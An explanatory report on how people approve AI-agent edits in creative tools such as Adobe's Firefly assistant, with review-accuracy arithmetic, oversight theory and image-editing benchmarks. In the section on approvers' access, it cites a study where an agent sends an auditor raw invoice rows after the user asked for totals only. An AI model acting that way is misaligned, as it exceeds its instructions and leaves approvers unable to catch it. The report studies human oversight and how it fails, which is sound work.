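# Human approval of AI-made changes on multimodal creative platforms

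## How the platforms work and where a person approves

A multimodal creative platform is software that uses generative AI to make and edit images, video and page layouts, and accepts several kinds of instruction. A user can type a request, draw a sketch, supply a reference image whose look the result should follow, or paint a mask to mark the area an edit may change. Some products also accept speech or a colleague's written comments. Multimodal prompting means giving a model more than one of these inputs together, such as a sentence and a mask.

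Early image generators made a picture from a sentence, and a user who disliked it wrote another sentence. Current platforms put more emphasis on refinement, adjusting part of an existing output towards what the user wants instead of generating a new one. Many also include a creative agent, an AI system that plans and carries out several editing steps across tools from one request.

An artist editing by hand decides on each change while making it, but an AI agent's changes need a separate approval step, where they wait for a person to accept, alter or reject them. This person, the reviewer, may be the artist, an editor or a client. Part of the reviewer's job is to catch unrequested changes, which are differences between the original and the edited work that nobody asked for, such as lettering on a label that shifted while the model was replacing the background.

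Adobe, which makes Photoshop and the video editor Premiere and competes with companies such as Canva and Figma, added one such agent to most of its products during 2026. On April 15, Adobe (2026) announced Firefly AI Assistant, a chat window where a user describes an outcome and the agent carries out the steps in Photoshop, Premiere, Lightroom and other programs. In June, Adobe (2026) released public betas of assistants built on the same agent inside Premiere, Photoshop, Illustrator, InDesign and Frame.io, its service for sharing unfinished work with reviewers. In November, Adobe (2026) added the animation program After Effects to the beta and previewed connections that will let other companies' agents edit Adobe files on the user's computer.

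### One photograph becomes a campaign

Suppose a designer has a studio photograph of a smartwatch and needs advertisements for six social platforms. She gives the agent the photograph and a line of text asking for the watch on a mossy rock in a forest at dawn. According to Adobe's *Firefly AI Assistant overview* (2026), the agent interprets the request, breaks it into steps and selects the tools. According to Adobe's *Firefly AI Assistant FAQ* (2026), it also picks the AI model unless she names one, and it can start a "skill", a prebuilt multi-step workflow, without her asking for it by name.

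Light is hard to describe in words, so she adds a reference image, perhaps last season's advertisement. The agent may also be using saved settings that she has forgotten about. Since November, Firefly users have been able to set colours, brand guidelines and product details once and have the agent apply them to every project.

The first results are close. Adobe's Precision Flow slider lets her move through variations made from a single prompt, from slight to drastic. Photoshop has a related control for the strength of one edit. Mynavi News' *Adobe MAX 2026現地レポート* (2026) describes a presenter at Adobe's November conference adding the Milky Way to a sunset, then sliding the effect back to about halfway.

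The forest is now right, but the strap is too dark. To fix it with a masked edit, she draws on the strap and types a few words. 9to5Mac gives "change this shoe" as a typical instruction for Photoshop's version of this tool. Adobe promises that its newest object-editing feature leaves everything outside the chosen part unchanged, and experiments on steering test that promise.

Resizing needs only a short command or a saved skill. In the example from Adobe's *Introducing Firefly AI Assistant*, the agent crops around the subject or generates extra scenery at the edges, adapts the picture to each platform's format, reduces the file sizes and saves the results to cloud storage. The tall version therefore includes some forest that the designer has never seen. Translation multiplies the files again, so six formats in five languages make thirty advertisements from one accepted picture.

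The client then uses Frame.io to add another kind of input, written comments pinned to spots in the image. To publish, someone chooses the campaign settings and clicks a button. Adobe's marketing product GenStudio can send finished advertisements directly to Amazon, LinkedIn and TikTok, according to destinationCRM's *Adobe Unveils a Vast Array of Innovations at Its MAX Event*. In a June post, Adobe described a comparable job, from brand identity through product video to platform variations, as "ready to publish in minutes". That may well be true of the production work, but inspecting thirty advertisements carefully would take longer.

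### Five decisions that go by the name of approval

At several points in this campaign, a person makes a decision that someone could truthfully report as approval of the work. These decisions differ in what the person saw, and even more in what happens if the person does nothing.

Choosing among variants comes first. The designer sees several versions of the forest scene, together or along a slider, and picks one. She can reject them all and lose only the credits that Adobe charges for most generative actions. If she does nothing, no version enters the work. But she is deciding which version is best, so she may pick one with the watch's crown on the wrong side, particularly if the crown has moved in all of them.

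In some tools, an edit appears as a preview and disappears unless the user keeps it. Adobe's agent often applies edits before the user reviews them. *Photoshop Desktop AI Assistant (Early Beta)* (Hook, 2026) describes a program that edits the whole composite and then leaves the user to review the result. In Premiere, changes also appear directly in the project, according to Adobe's help page for the assistant, and the editor can carry on with other work while they arrive. These changes stay unless the editor steps back through the ordinary undo history or uses one button to reset the edits from the last exchange with the assistant.

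Premiere has an optional approval step. A button beside the prompt offers three modes: the assistant asks for approval before every action, only before writing files to disk or generating media, or never. Adobe's help page doesn't list a default. In the second mode, whether the assistant asks depends on the type of action, regardless of how much it changes the film. Based on Adobe's description, the assistant could rearrange the clips on the timeline without asking but would need approval to save a caption file.

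One approval of a plan or a batch covers many changes. In November Adobe (2026) gave the Firefly assistant a Plan Mode, in which the user reviews, edits and approves the agent's plan before it starts. The user can also let the agent run on its own. If the user does nothing, the agent waits in Plan Mode but goes ahead when running on its own. Rejecting a plan wastes almost no work because the agent hasn't made a picture yet, but the user also has no picture to inspect. For example, "Extend the background to a vertical format" is a sensible step, but the user can't tell from the plan whether the extension will add a second strap to the watch in the picture.

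Batches pose the opposite problem, because the images already exist but there are too many to review easily. Adobe's Illustrator assistant can produce 50 versioned files from a spreadsheet, and Adobe (2025) introduced a tool for editing thousands of images at once. A bad batch is easy to undo as long as the originals survive and nobody has sent the new files anywhere.

Clients sign off outside the editing program. According to *Frame.io for creatives*, reviewers can anchor comments anywhere on an asset and compare versions side by side. The client usually doesn't have the layers or the prompt, and if the agent made both versions, comparing them won't show how far either has departed from the original photograph. If the client doesn't reply, the job normally waits until a deadline or a contract clause makes the silence count as consent. If the client withdraws approval, the software can restore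 an earlier version in seconds, but the printer may already have the approved one.

The last decision is leaving a platform's default-on variation running. With default-on variation, the platform alters an advertisement with AI and publishes the result unless the owner has switched the feature off. Advertisers have complained about such alterations on Meta and TikTok. The owner sees a switch in the campaign settings, possibly only once and possibly before any variation exists. Turning it off can stop new versions but cannot recall those the public has already seen. By the definition above, this process has no approval step, because no change waits for a person's decision.

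By contrast, Adobe's *After Effects AI Assistant overview* (2026) states that the assistant stays off for enterprise users until an administrator assigns access. Adobe's "always-on agents", previewed in November, are harder to classify. A user has to delegate the work to them, but they then go on preparing content for different channels after the user has left the desk. The user makes a real decision by delegating the work, but makes it before any of the content exists.

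### When a client's comment becomes the instruction

Ordinarily, a designer reads the feedback and makes the change. In Adobe's tutorial *1.5.2 Approvals with Frame.io*, the reviewer pins a comment asking for a button to be reworded and sets the file's status to "Needs Review". Someone then opens the design in Adobe Express and types the new wording by hand. That person can question or refuse the request.

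Adobe's April announcement described a shorter chain. Creators would be able to ask the assistant to share work in Frame.io, and the assistant would interpret the stakeholders' feedback and "automatically apply changes using the best tools". Adobe's introductory blog post said the assistant would gather feedback and "apply the changes you want", which could mean that the creator chooses among the comments first. The Dieline's *Adobe MAX 2025 Recap* describes an earlier example from Adobe's 2025 conference. A presenter used the directions in a client's email as the prompt for editing an invitation, and in that case the presenter was at the screen when the result appeared.

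Adobe's announcements and help documents do not establish that the changes wait for a second approval. The April announcement describes no such step, and neither the assistant's help overview of June 20 nor its FAQ of September 28 covers the Frame.io function. The June expansion let creators invite collaborators to review work inside the Firefly assistant before publishing, and it gave Frame.io an assistant that helps to "surface feedback across revisions". Both features are useful to a reviewer, but neither requires anyone to approve an applied change before it becomes part of the final file.

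Users have some general controls. Plan Mode would presumably cover a plan that the agent drew up from client comments, although Adobe's November announcement does not mention that case. The help overview tells users that they can step in at any point to accept or reject suggested improvements, but this relies on the user to interrupt and does not require the agent to wait. The agent probably makes the changes first and a person reviews them afterwards, as in Photoshop and Premiere. This is an inference from one adverb and from how related products behave. Anyone with access to the function could check it by leaving a comment on a test file.

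It matters whether a person approves the work before or after the agent's last edit. Suppose one of the thirty advertisements shows a runner wearing the watch, and the client writes "the face is too dark". A designer would ask which face. The agent might do the same, since Adobe says it asks contextual questions. But if it guesses and brightens the runner's face when the client meant the watch's, the mistake will be caught only if someone opens the file again. The risk is greatest when the client has approved the work subject to that one change. The client then considers the matter closed, the designer has not touched the file, and nobody has inspected the edited version.

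Other companies' agents complicate approval further. Adobe already offers its tools through ChatGPT and Claude. In November it previewed connections that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an AI agent to operate other software, and it plans a private beta for early 2027. In the keynote, an OpenAI agent turned a Photoshop poster into several sizes and languages, and an Anthropic model separated an Illustrator design into colour plates for screen printing. Adobe says that layers remain editable and that the designer can step in at any time. The same agent could also fetch a brief from Google Docs and share the result with colleagues in Slack, all in the same workflow. If nothing pauses that workflow, the colleagues may see the poster before the designer does. Adobe did not specify in its announcement whether its own software or the other company's would provide the pause.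 Its chief technology officer, Ely Greenfield, told reporters that the company was still working out how much the connections would be able to do.

### What the file records

These programs keep a good deal of evidence of how a picture was changed. A Photoshop file consists of stacked layers that a user can hide or change one at a time. If an AI edit is on its own layer, the user can hide that layer to see the earlier picture, which is a quick and fairly good way to check for unrequested changes. Photoshop's new Quick Compare feature allows the same check by showing the picture before and after an edit.

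According to Adobe's *Use AI Assisted Editor* (2026), Photoshop flattens a layered document when the user switches to its simplified AI mode. When the user returns to the full editor, Photoshop adds the latest output as one new layer on top of the stack. A designer who made six edits in the simplified mode can still compare the whole result with the original, but she cannot hide only the fourth edit, because it has no separate layer.

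Premiere keeps the assistant's edits in its undo history and saves the conversation as part of the project. An expandable view shows how the assistant interpreted each request, the steps it planned, and the tools and models it used. Adobe recommends this view for catching misunderstandings early. Review services such as Frame.io keep each version of a file with its comments. These records are worth keeping together, because a reviewer needs both the earlier picture and the request to recognise an unrequested change. Firefly users can delete their chats, which may leave an edited picture with no record of what was requested.

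Content Credentials are another kind of record, made for people outside the project. They are signed metadata attached to a file that describe where it came from and which tools, including AI tools, changed it. The signature makes later tampering with the record detectable. Adobe also sells a service that embeds these credentials at scale, destinationCRM reported. Because software can add credentials to thousands of files without anyone opening them, a credential does not prove that a person reviewed the file.

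Layers and histories also don't show whether a person checked an edit. Suppose two designers each receive the brightened runner. The first enlarges the picture, checks the watch against the photograph and keeps the edit. The second is at lunch and never looks at it, so the edit stays. Their files can carry identical layers, histories and credentials. Even an "approved" status in a review service shows only that somebody changed a field.

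If the second designer's action counts as approval, it is rubber-stamping, which means approving without an inspection that could have led to rejection. People also rubber-stamp changes while looking at the picture. Automation bias is giving an automated output more weight than the available evidence supports, as when a reviewer assumes the watch is correct because the software has usually been right. Habituation is paying less attention to a request after it has been repeated many times without harm. Premiere's strictest mode could plausibly cause habituation because it asks before every action.

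A log of decisions shows a reviewer's approval rate, the share of all proposed changes that the reviewer accepts. An approval rate of 98 per cent could come from someone who approves changes without checking them or from a careful reviewer using a very good tool. Distinguishing between them requires the hit rate, the share of defective changes that the reviewer rejects, which can't be calculated without knowing which changes were defective.

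## Theory: what an approval step can catch

If we assume a number of defects, we can calculate how many would get past different reviewers. Suppose the smartwatch campaign grows to 1,000 resized banners and 40 of them have a material defect, meaning one that would make the client refuse the banner if she noticed it, such as a second strap or a wrong price.

Let p be the share of proposed changes with a material defect, h the hit rate, and f the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The approval rate is then

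A = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

The first term is the defective changes the reviewer misses, and the second is the sound changes the reviewer accepts. The defective share of published work is p(1 − h)/A. All values below for p, h, f and reviewing time are illustrative. Measured hit rates come from experiments on reviewing.

| Situation | Defects among 1,000 banners | Hit rate (h) | Sound banners rejected (f) | Banners approved | Defects published |
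|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 40 | 80% | 5% | 920 | 8 (0.87%) |
| Hasty reviewer | 40 | 30% | 1% | about 978 | 28 (2.9%) |
| No inspection | 40 | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 40 (4%) |
| Better generator, careful reviewer | 15 | 80% | 1% | about 978 | 3 (0.31%) |

The hasty reviewer and the careful reviewer with a better generator both approve 97.8% of the banners, but the hasty one publishes about nine times as many defects. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show how carefully someone reviews. Someone who rejected every tenth banner without opening it would approve 90% of them, and about 4% of the published work would still be defective.

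The two rates h and f tend to move together, because a reviewer who rejects more readily catches more defects and also throws out more good work. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this with signal detection theory, which separates two things that a hit rate mixes up. As *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains, one is sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from noise, and the other is the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before acting. Sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. (Studies differ in their labels. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts the acceptance of correct advice as a hit, although d′ comes out the same.)

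On these figures, the careful reviewer in the first row has a sensitivity of about 2.5 and the hasty one about 1.8. If the careful reviewer only became more reluctant to reject, so that f fell from 5% to 1%, the hit rate would drop to about 56%. The hasty reviewer's hit rate is only 30%, so this person must also be worse at seeing defects. A manager can correct reluctance by telling reviewers that a rejection does little harm, but a reviewer with poor sensitivity needs more time, a larger picture or a better comparison with the original.

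### Time and the second reviewer

Inspecting 1,000 banners takes 8 hours 20 minutes at 30 seconds each, or 50 minutes at 3 seconds each. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, meaning that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must fit within the reviewer's available time. A designer with two free hours could inspect 240 banners at 30 seconds each. If she approved the other 760 without inspecting them, she would catch about 8 of the 40 defects and publish about 32, even if she detected 80% of the defects in the banners she inspected.

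Naito developed this argument for patent offices, courts and academic journals, where outsiders decide how much work arrives, and did not calibrate it against data. A studio is in an easier position because it can order fewer banners, but it may well order more. If a better generator cuts the defect share to 1.5% and the studio responds by ordering 3,000 banners, it starts with 45 defects, up from 40.

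Naito also points out that an institution sees only the errors its reviewers detect. Of the original 40 defects, the careful reviewer would report 32 and the hasty one 12. If the hasty reviewer replaced the careful one, a manager who judged the generator by reported defects would wrongly think it had improved.

Adding a second reviewer helps most when the two work independently. If each has a hit rate of 80%, then 20% of the defects pass the first reviewer and a fifth of those pass the second, so 4% get through. If the second reviewer relies on the first one's approval and drops to a hit rate of 30%, 14% get through. Out of 40 defects, the independent pair would publish one or two on average, and the other pair would publish five or six. A second reviewer also increases the number of sound banners rejected by mistake. Two independent reviewers who each wrongly reject 5% of sound banners would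 together reject about 94 of the 960.

Independence is hard to arrange. A client who opens a file marked "approved" already knows what the designer thought. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, discuss how AI output can similarly anchor people's judgment and make them notice whatever agrees with it. One remedy they mention is to have people make up their own minds before they see the output. *Beyond AI advice* likewise favours combining separate human and AI judgments over having the person take the AI's advice. Separate reviews aren't enough, however, if both reviewers lack the same evidence. Two people who have never seen the studio photograph will probably both miss a crown that has moved to the wrong side of the watch.

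### What a reviewer needs

The formula takes h as given. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions a person must meet before their oversight can reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They regard effectiveness as a matter of degree, so how much of each condition a reviewer needs depends on the job.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A designer has it if she can reject the altered strap and restore the original before anyone publishes the banner. She lacks it if the platform has already published the banner and her "reject" button only changes her own copy. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options" and give a broken stop button as an example. Time pressure can also remove a real option, for instance if the agent sends the files to the printer a few seconds after showing them.

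Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to choose well, which doesn't require perfect knowledge. For an image edit, that usually means having the original picture and the request. The reviewer may also need to know the product, such as where the crown belongs, or the market, since a correctly translated slogan can still sound rude.

The fact an approver is missing often lies several steps back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows after the user had said to send totals only. Similarly, a request to export thirty advertisements does not show that step two altered the logo. In the paper's exploratory study with 80 unpaid volunteers, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe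 requests when they saw a plain prompt and 24.2% when the interface assembled the relevant history. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the history and 16.3 without it. The study tested permissions for software agents. An image reviewer can see part of the evidence in the picture itself, so the size of the effect may be different for image review.

Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and follow through with it, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues use the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Similarly, a designer who has reviewed about seven hundred banners may still be looking at the screen but no longer checking the banners.

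The reviewer must also have fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly. A freelancer who earns a fee for each delivered banner has a reason to overlook a faint second strap. So does an art director who is responsible for both quality and the deadline. Accountability may make reviewers more attentive, but if a rejection requires a written explanation and an approval doesn't, a reviewer may approve work she knows is wrong.

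A reviewer could meet all four conditions and still fail if the defect is practically invisible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the detectability of errors alongside the overseer's ability and the available interventions. It also includes the risks that human intervention introduces, which in the banner example means good banners being rejected. Employers can influence some of these conditions through job design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and work psychology, and suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

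### The case against relying on a reviewer

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", then add monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill and a good understanding of what the system is doing, but operators get little practice while the automation works. Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep watching a source on which very little happens, a point quoted from her paper in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020). The central irony, according to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), is that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

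A designer who stops cutting out objects by hand may become slower to recognise a badly cut edge. Better generators also make defects rarer, which makes checking for them more tedious. At p = 4%, an average of one banner in 25 has a defect, and at p = 0.1%, one in 1,000 does.

The best reply to Bainbridge's argument is that a designer can compare a still image with the original for as long as she likes, whereas Bainbridge's operators had to diagnose a fault and act while the plant was running. Checking is also often easier than making. Almost anyone can spot a second strap, including the many people who could not paint the forest. Bainbridge also discussed ways to ease the operator's problems and did not treat the operator's failure as inevitable. The reply is weaker for video, where a thorough check takes at least as long as the clip, and it does not address boredom.

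Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on tools such as the risk scores that judges see before sentencing. He found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. People tend to follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations of the algorithm often don't help. Green concludes that required oversight can legitimise a flawed system. Because a person will check the tool, officials adopt one they would otherwise distrust, then blame that person when the check fails. A creative platform could likewise use an accept button to justify releasing an error-prone editor and to blame users for the errors they miss.

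Green would rather improve the algorithm or stop using it, and the banner figures partly support him. If the studio keeps the hasty reviewer but cuts the defect share from 4% to 1.5%, published defects fall from 28 to 10 or 11. Hiring the careful reviewer instead reduces them to 8. But if the careful reviewer takes 30 seconds per banner and the hasty one takes 3, the studio spends another seven and a half hours on review and loses almost 40 more sound banners.

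Some of the guidance Green surveyed treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The studio with the better generator and the careful reviewer could fail that test because its agreement rate is 97.8%, while a person who rejects every tenth banner without looking would be more likely to pass. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) sets a more useful standard, under which effective oversight must have a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. For the banners, that means showing that review lowers the share of defective published work without discarding too much good work.

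Green's evidence also applies only partly to images, because a designer can see whether the watch has two straps, whereas a judge can't see whether a defendant will reoffend. Sterz and colleagues read the wider research as mixed and point to cases in which operators did catch automated errors. Green himself calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question and sees promise in having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. These points do more to answer his doubts about reviewers' ability than his doubts about legitimacy. If a platform imitates a living illustrator without her permission, a reviewer who catches every wrong strap and price only makes the service look more respectable.

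*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is mainly about blame. Elish analysed high-profile accidents involving automated systems, and their media coverage, and described how responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to the summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

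Suppose a designer has ten minutes to review thirty advertisements and clicks "accept all". If a customer later finds an error, such as a second strap on a product, the agency and the software company can both truthfully say that a person approved the advertisement. Adobe and the Australian broadcaster Nine News had a similar dispute over who was responsible for an altered photograph.

A blamed reviewer isn't necessarily a scapegoat. Sterz and colleagues hold people morally responsible if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. By that test, a designer is responsible for the strap if she had the original photograph, enough time and a working reject button, but not if she never saw the vertical version. Several people can be responsible at once, including the manager who allowed ten minutes for the job. To apply the test, an investigator needs to know what the reviewer could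 see and how long she had.

### How often should an agent stop and ask?

So far the reviewer has looked at finished banners. An agent that makes twelve edits in a row could ask for approval after every edit, only at the end, or at selected points between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a decision-theoretic model of this choice in *When Should Users Check?*, presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. They use it to find the schedule of checks that minimises the expected time to finish the task correctly.

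Each check takes the user some time, but skipping checks risks losing more time later, because in the model every step after an uncorrected mistake is also wrong. If a check after step j reveals a problem, the user goes back to the last approved step and inspects the steps one by one until she finds the first bad one, step m. She then explains the correction, and the agent redoes the j − m + 1 steps from m to j. The model weights each possible location of the first error by its probability, adds the expected time for the rest of the task, and works backwards from the last step to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time.

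If an agent masks the wrong object at step 2 of 12 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps. Zhou and colleagues put the time to redo an image-editing step at 10 seconds, so this takes 110 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent redoes only three steps, which takes 30 seconds. The early check saves 80 seconds of rework, well over the 10 seconds that Zhou and colleagues allowed for a check in their image-editing simulation. It would be wasted if the first four steps were right.

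How often a person should check the work depends largely on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step image edit, the best schedule is to check nearly every step when the agent gets each step right 70% of the time or less. At 99%, the best schedule is a single check at the end, even though about one run in seven would contain an error by then. Longer gaps between checks also make more sense when checks are slow or errors are easy to fix.

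Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent. Intermediate checks reduced average completion time by 13.54% across three kinds of task, compared with a single check at the end. For image editing, the reduction was 7.46%, or about 17 seconds. The checks cut completion time by roughly 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

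The model assumes that a user who checks a step will always judge it correctly, with a hit rate of 100% and no false rejections. In Zhou and colleagues' own preliminary study with eight people, however, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The schedule also doesn't account for habituation, which could do the most harm with an unreliable agent, because the model schedules the most checks in that case.

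The current version also counts only time, so it leaves out the cost of reprinting 10,000 wrongly cropped copies. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. For a creative agent, publishing and sending files to print would be obvious candidates.

### When nobody agrees on what a defect is

Zhou and colleagues restrict their model to tasks with a clear distinction between correct and incorrect outputs. The banner formula needs the same restriction, because p is undefined without it. Anyone would call a second strap a defect, but a gloomy forest may be the designer's best idea and also the reason the client rejects the whole campaign. If a reviewer rejects 60 gloomy banners, the client counts them as hits, while the designer counts them as good pictures lost.

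Similar disagreements arise even where people have a number to go by. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system whose provider regards its output as fair if the selection rate for a minority group is at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but the person overseeing the system may still have to decide whether such a small difference shows unfairness. In Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, an agent booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants struggled to say whether that was an error.

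A studio can turn some matters of taste into defects by agreeing on a rule beforehand. Once the client has set the brand colour and a tolerance, a strap whose colour falls outside that range is wrong even if everyone likes it. Unrequested changes are easier to identify than bad ones, but a reviewer still has to judge which matter, because the client may be pleased that the agent removed a distracting branch nobody mentioned.

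The model is least useful when a designer chooses among variants. Suppose all four versions of the forest scene are free of errors and she picks the dullest. Under the formula, her choice is correct because the picture has no errors, but the client may have missed out on the best advertisement of the four.

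## Experiments on steering: do models change only what creatives ask?

The banner calculations took the number of defects as given. Some of those defects arise because an image model instructed to edit a photograph often generates a new one that closely resembles it, instead of retouching the original.

### From an instruction to a picture

Most open image models work on a compressed version of a picture. An encoder turns the picture into a small grid of numbers, the latent representation, and a decoder turns the grid back into pixels. To make a picture, the model starts with a grid of random noise and removes the noise step by step. Conditioning means supplying extra information during those steps to guide the result toward the picture the user wants. OpenAI and Google publish less about their closed models, GPT Image and Nano Banana, so this description fits open models best.

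A text encoder converts the words into lists of numbers that influence every step of generation. "Mossy" makes green, uneven texture more likely where the rock is forming. The software doesn't carry out the words as a series of commands, so "keep the watch as it is" also only makes an unchanged watch more likely.

A reference image also goes through an encoder, which converts it into numbers. Depending on the system, these numbers may capture only the image's general look, such as its palette and lighting, or enough detail to reproduce a particular product. In an instruction edit, the designer's own photograph enters the model in much the same way, and the model uses it as information to produce a whole new picture.

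Image tools can treat a sketch as an outline to follow or as an instruction to carry out. Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026), in *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, used ControlNet-Scribble, an added network that takes a line drawing and steers the image model towards a picture with similar outlines. Park, George and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, treated drawn marks as instructions. In their prototype, a language model interprets the marks, assigns the request to one of seven types of edit and writes it out for the image model. If a user draws an arrow from a vase to a windowsill, the image model receives a written request to move the vase, whereas ControlNet-Scribble would probably produce something shaped like an arrow.

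Some software gives the mask to the model only as a hint, so the model may still change the area outside it. Other software overwrites that area with the compressed original at every step, so the model only fills in the masked area. Even then, the decoder rebuilds the whole picture from its compressed form and can alter fine detail anywhere. To restore the original pixels exactly, the software has to paste them from the original file over the finished result. A designer can check this by subtracting one picture from the other. The area outside the mask should be solid black.

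Without that last step, even a tiny edit can affect the whole picture. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes a test in which Nano Banana edited a four-panel page. Each instruction named one panel, but the model visibly re-rendered the full page every time. Faint compression-like noise appeared after the first edit and worsened with each later one. The paper attributes this to repeated encoding and decoding, which loses a little information each time, and suggests that professional tools will probably need a mask and a copy-and-paste fallback for the parts nobody wants to edit.

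Masks have their own problems. If the designer moves the watch into dawn light, its shadow has to change too, and the shadow may lie outside the mask. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) found that protecting the area outside a mask could leave marks resembling a badly stitched panorama, mainly where the base model had also shifted the viewpoint. The method in that paper preserved the compressed version of the picture. Pasting the original pixels back avoids loss outside the mask but can still leave a visible seam. A mask also doesn't protect anything inside its border, so a loose mask around the strap exposes part of the watch case to changes.

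Adobe promises that object edits leave the rest of the picture alone. This will be exactly true if the feature pastes the original pixels back, but only approximately true if it relies on the model to reproduce them. A designer could check which by subtracting the original picture from the edited one, provided they still have the original file and haven't resized either picture.

Extending a picture raises a separate problem because the model has to make up what the photograph doesn't show. To make a tall banner from a wide photograph, the software places the photograph on a taller canvas and has the model fill the empty strips. The model can draw on the visible part of the picture, the prompt and whatever it learned in training. If the studio photograph cuts off the strap above the buckle, the model has to invent a buckle. The altered Nine News photograph also came from an image extension.

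Extending an image can leave the original pixels unchanged, so a banner could get a perfect score on an automatic preservation test even if the added forest contains a second strap. The reviewer has no earlier version of the added area to compare it with, so she has to know the product or look for another photograph of it.

### Scoring the parts that should stay the same

*Rethinking Where to Edit* used difference maps, which show where an edited picture differs from the original. The maps showed that the base editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, tended to change areas unrelated to the instruction. However, a harmless shift in brightness may stand out more on such a map than one wrong digit on a watch face.

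To compare models, researchers need a metric that penalises both preserving too much of the original picture and preserving too little. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (2025) illustrates these failures with two deliberately bad edits. One is the original picture with noise added, and the other is a new picture generated from the instruction alone. A metric that compares only the result with the instruction can't properly penalise the second, so the paper's metric scores the region to change and the region to keep separately.

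For the benchmark in *MCIE* (2026), experts marked those regions by hand on 400 images, with edit requests of one to four parts. GPT-4o then rated how well the edits followed the request, from 1 to 10, and how consistent the unedited regions remained, from 1 to 5.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EdiVal-Agent*, automated more of the process. Their system lists the objects in a photograph and tracks which ones the instructions have touched. It then compares the untouched objects and the background with the original, using software that summarises what an image region contains:

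consistency = ½ × (background similarity + average similarity of untouched objects)

Suppose the background of the forest scene scores 0.95 and the two untouched objects, the rock and the watch case, score 0.90 and 0.80. The objects average 0.85, and averaging that with the background score gives the picture 0.90. The client cared about the watch case, but the average partly hides its low score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose this comparison over a pixel-by-pixel one because shifting an object slightly can produce a large pixel difference even when the object is intact. That makes sense for comparing models, though a packaging designer may care a great deal about a logo that has moved two millimetres.

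One benchmark has 572 photographs, each with three successive edits, and its updated results cover 16 models up to March 2026. GPT-Image-1.5 carried out the first edit correctly 75% of the time and all three edits 40% of the time. Its consistency score fell from 94.5 to 88.5 out of 100 over the three edits. ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 completed all three edits slightly more often, at 42%, but ended with a lower consistency score of 85.9.

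Much of the decline in successful edits would occur even if models were no worse at later edits than at the first. A model with a 75% chance of success on each edit would complete all three 42% of the time if its mistakes were independent. GPT-Image-1.5 came close to that. Qwen-Image-Edit succeeded on 73% of first edits, which implies about 39% for all three, but it completed all three only 23% of the time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suspect that this model learned to edit real photographs and edits its own output poorly.

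Making the requested edits and leaving the rest of the image unchanged are separate abilities in these results. FLUX.1 Kontext dev had the best consistency score after three edits, 90.2, but completed all three only 17% of the time. GPT-Image-1 completed all three 38% of the time and scored 75.5 on consistency. A model could score perfectly on consistency by returning every photograph unchanged.

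Newer versions seem to preserve more. After three edits, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 13 points higher on consistency than GPT-Image-1 and had a slightly better success rate. GPT-Image-1 also tended to beautify photographs. After one edit, its pictures scored 2.27 points higher than the originals on an automatic measure of human preference, while GPT-Image-1.5 changed that score by only 0.22. A designer comparing two results side by side may well choose the prettier one, even if it is prettier because the model smoothed a texture she wanted to keep.

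To check their automatic scores, Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected 4,576 human judgments. Raters saw the original picture, the edited one and the instruction, and judged whether the edit followed the instruction. The automatic score matched their judgments 81.3% of the time, close to the 85.5% agreement among raters. The raters weren't asked to look for unrequested changes, so this check supports the instruction score more directly than the consistency score.

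None of the nine instruction types in that benchmark involves extending a picture. The models had more trouble with some types than others. Nano Banana did relatively well at changing colours and materials but poorly at moving objects or changing their number, so a designer who asks for three watches should check how many appear in the result.

Some changes are correct even though nobody asked for them. If a designer changes one value in a bar chart, the height of the bar should change too. *Pixels or Code?* (2026) covers edits to structured images in which one local instruction implies several updates. It separately scores the requested edit, the dependent updates and the preservation of unaffected content. Similarly, when the sale price in an advertisement changes, the model may also need to update the words "20% off".

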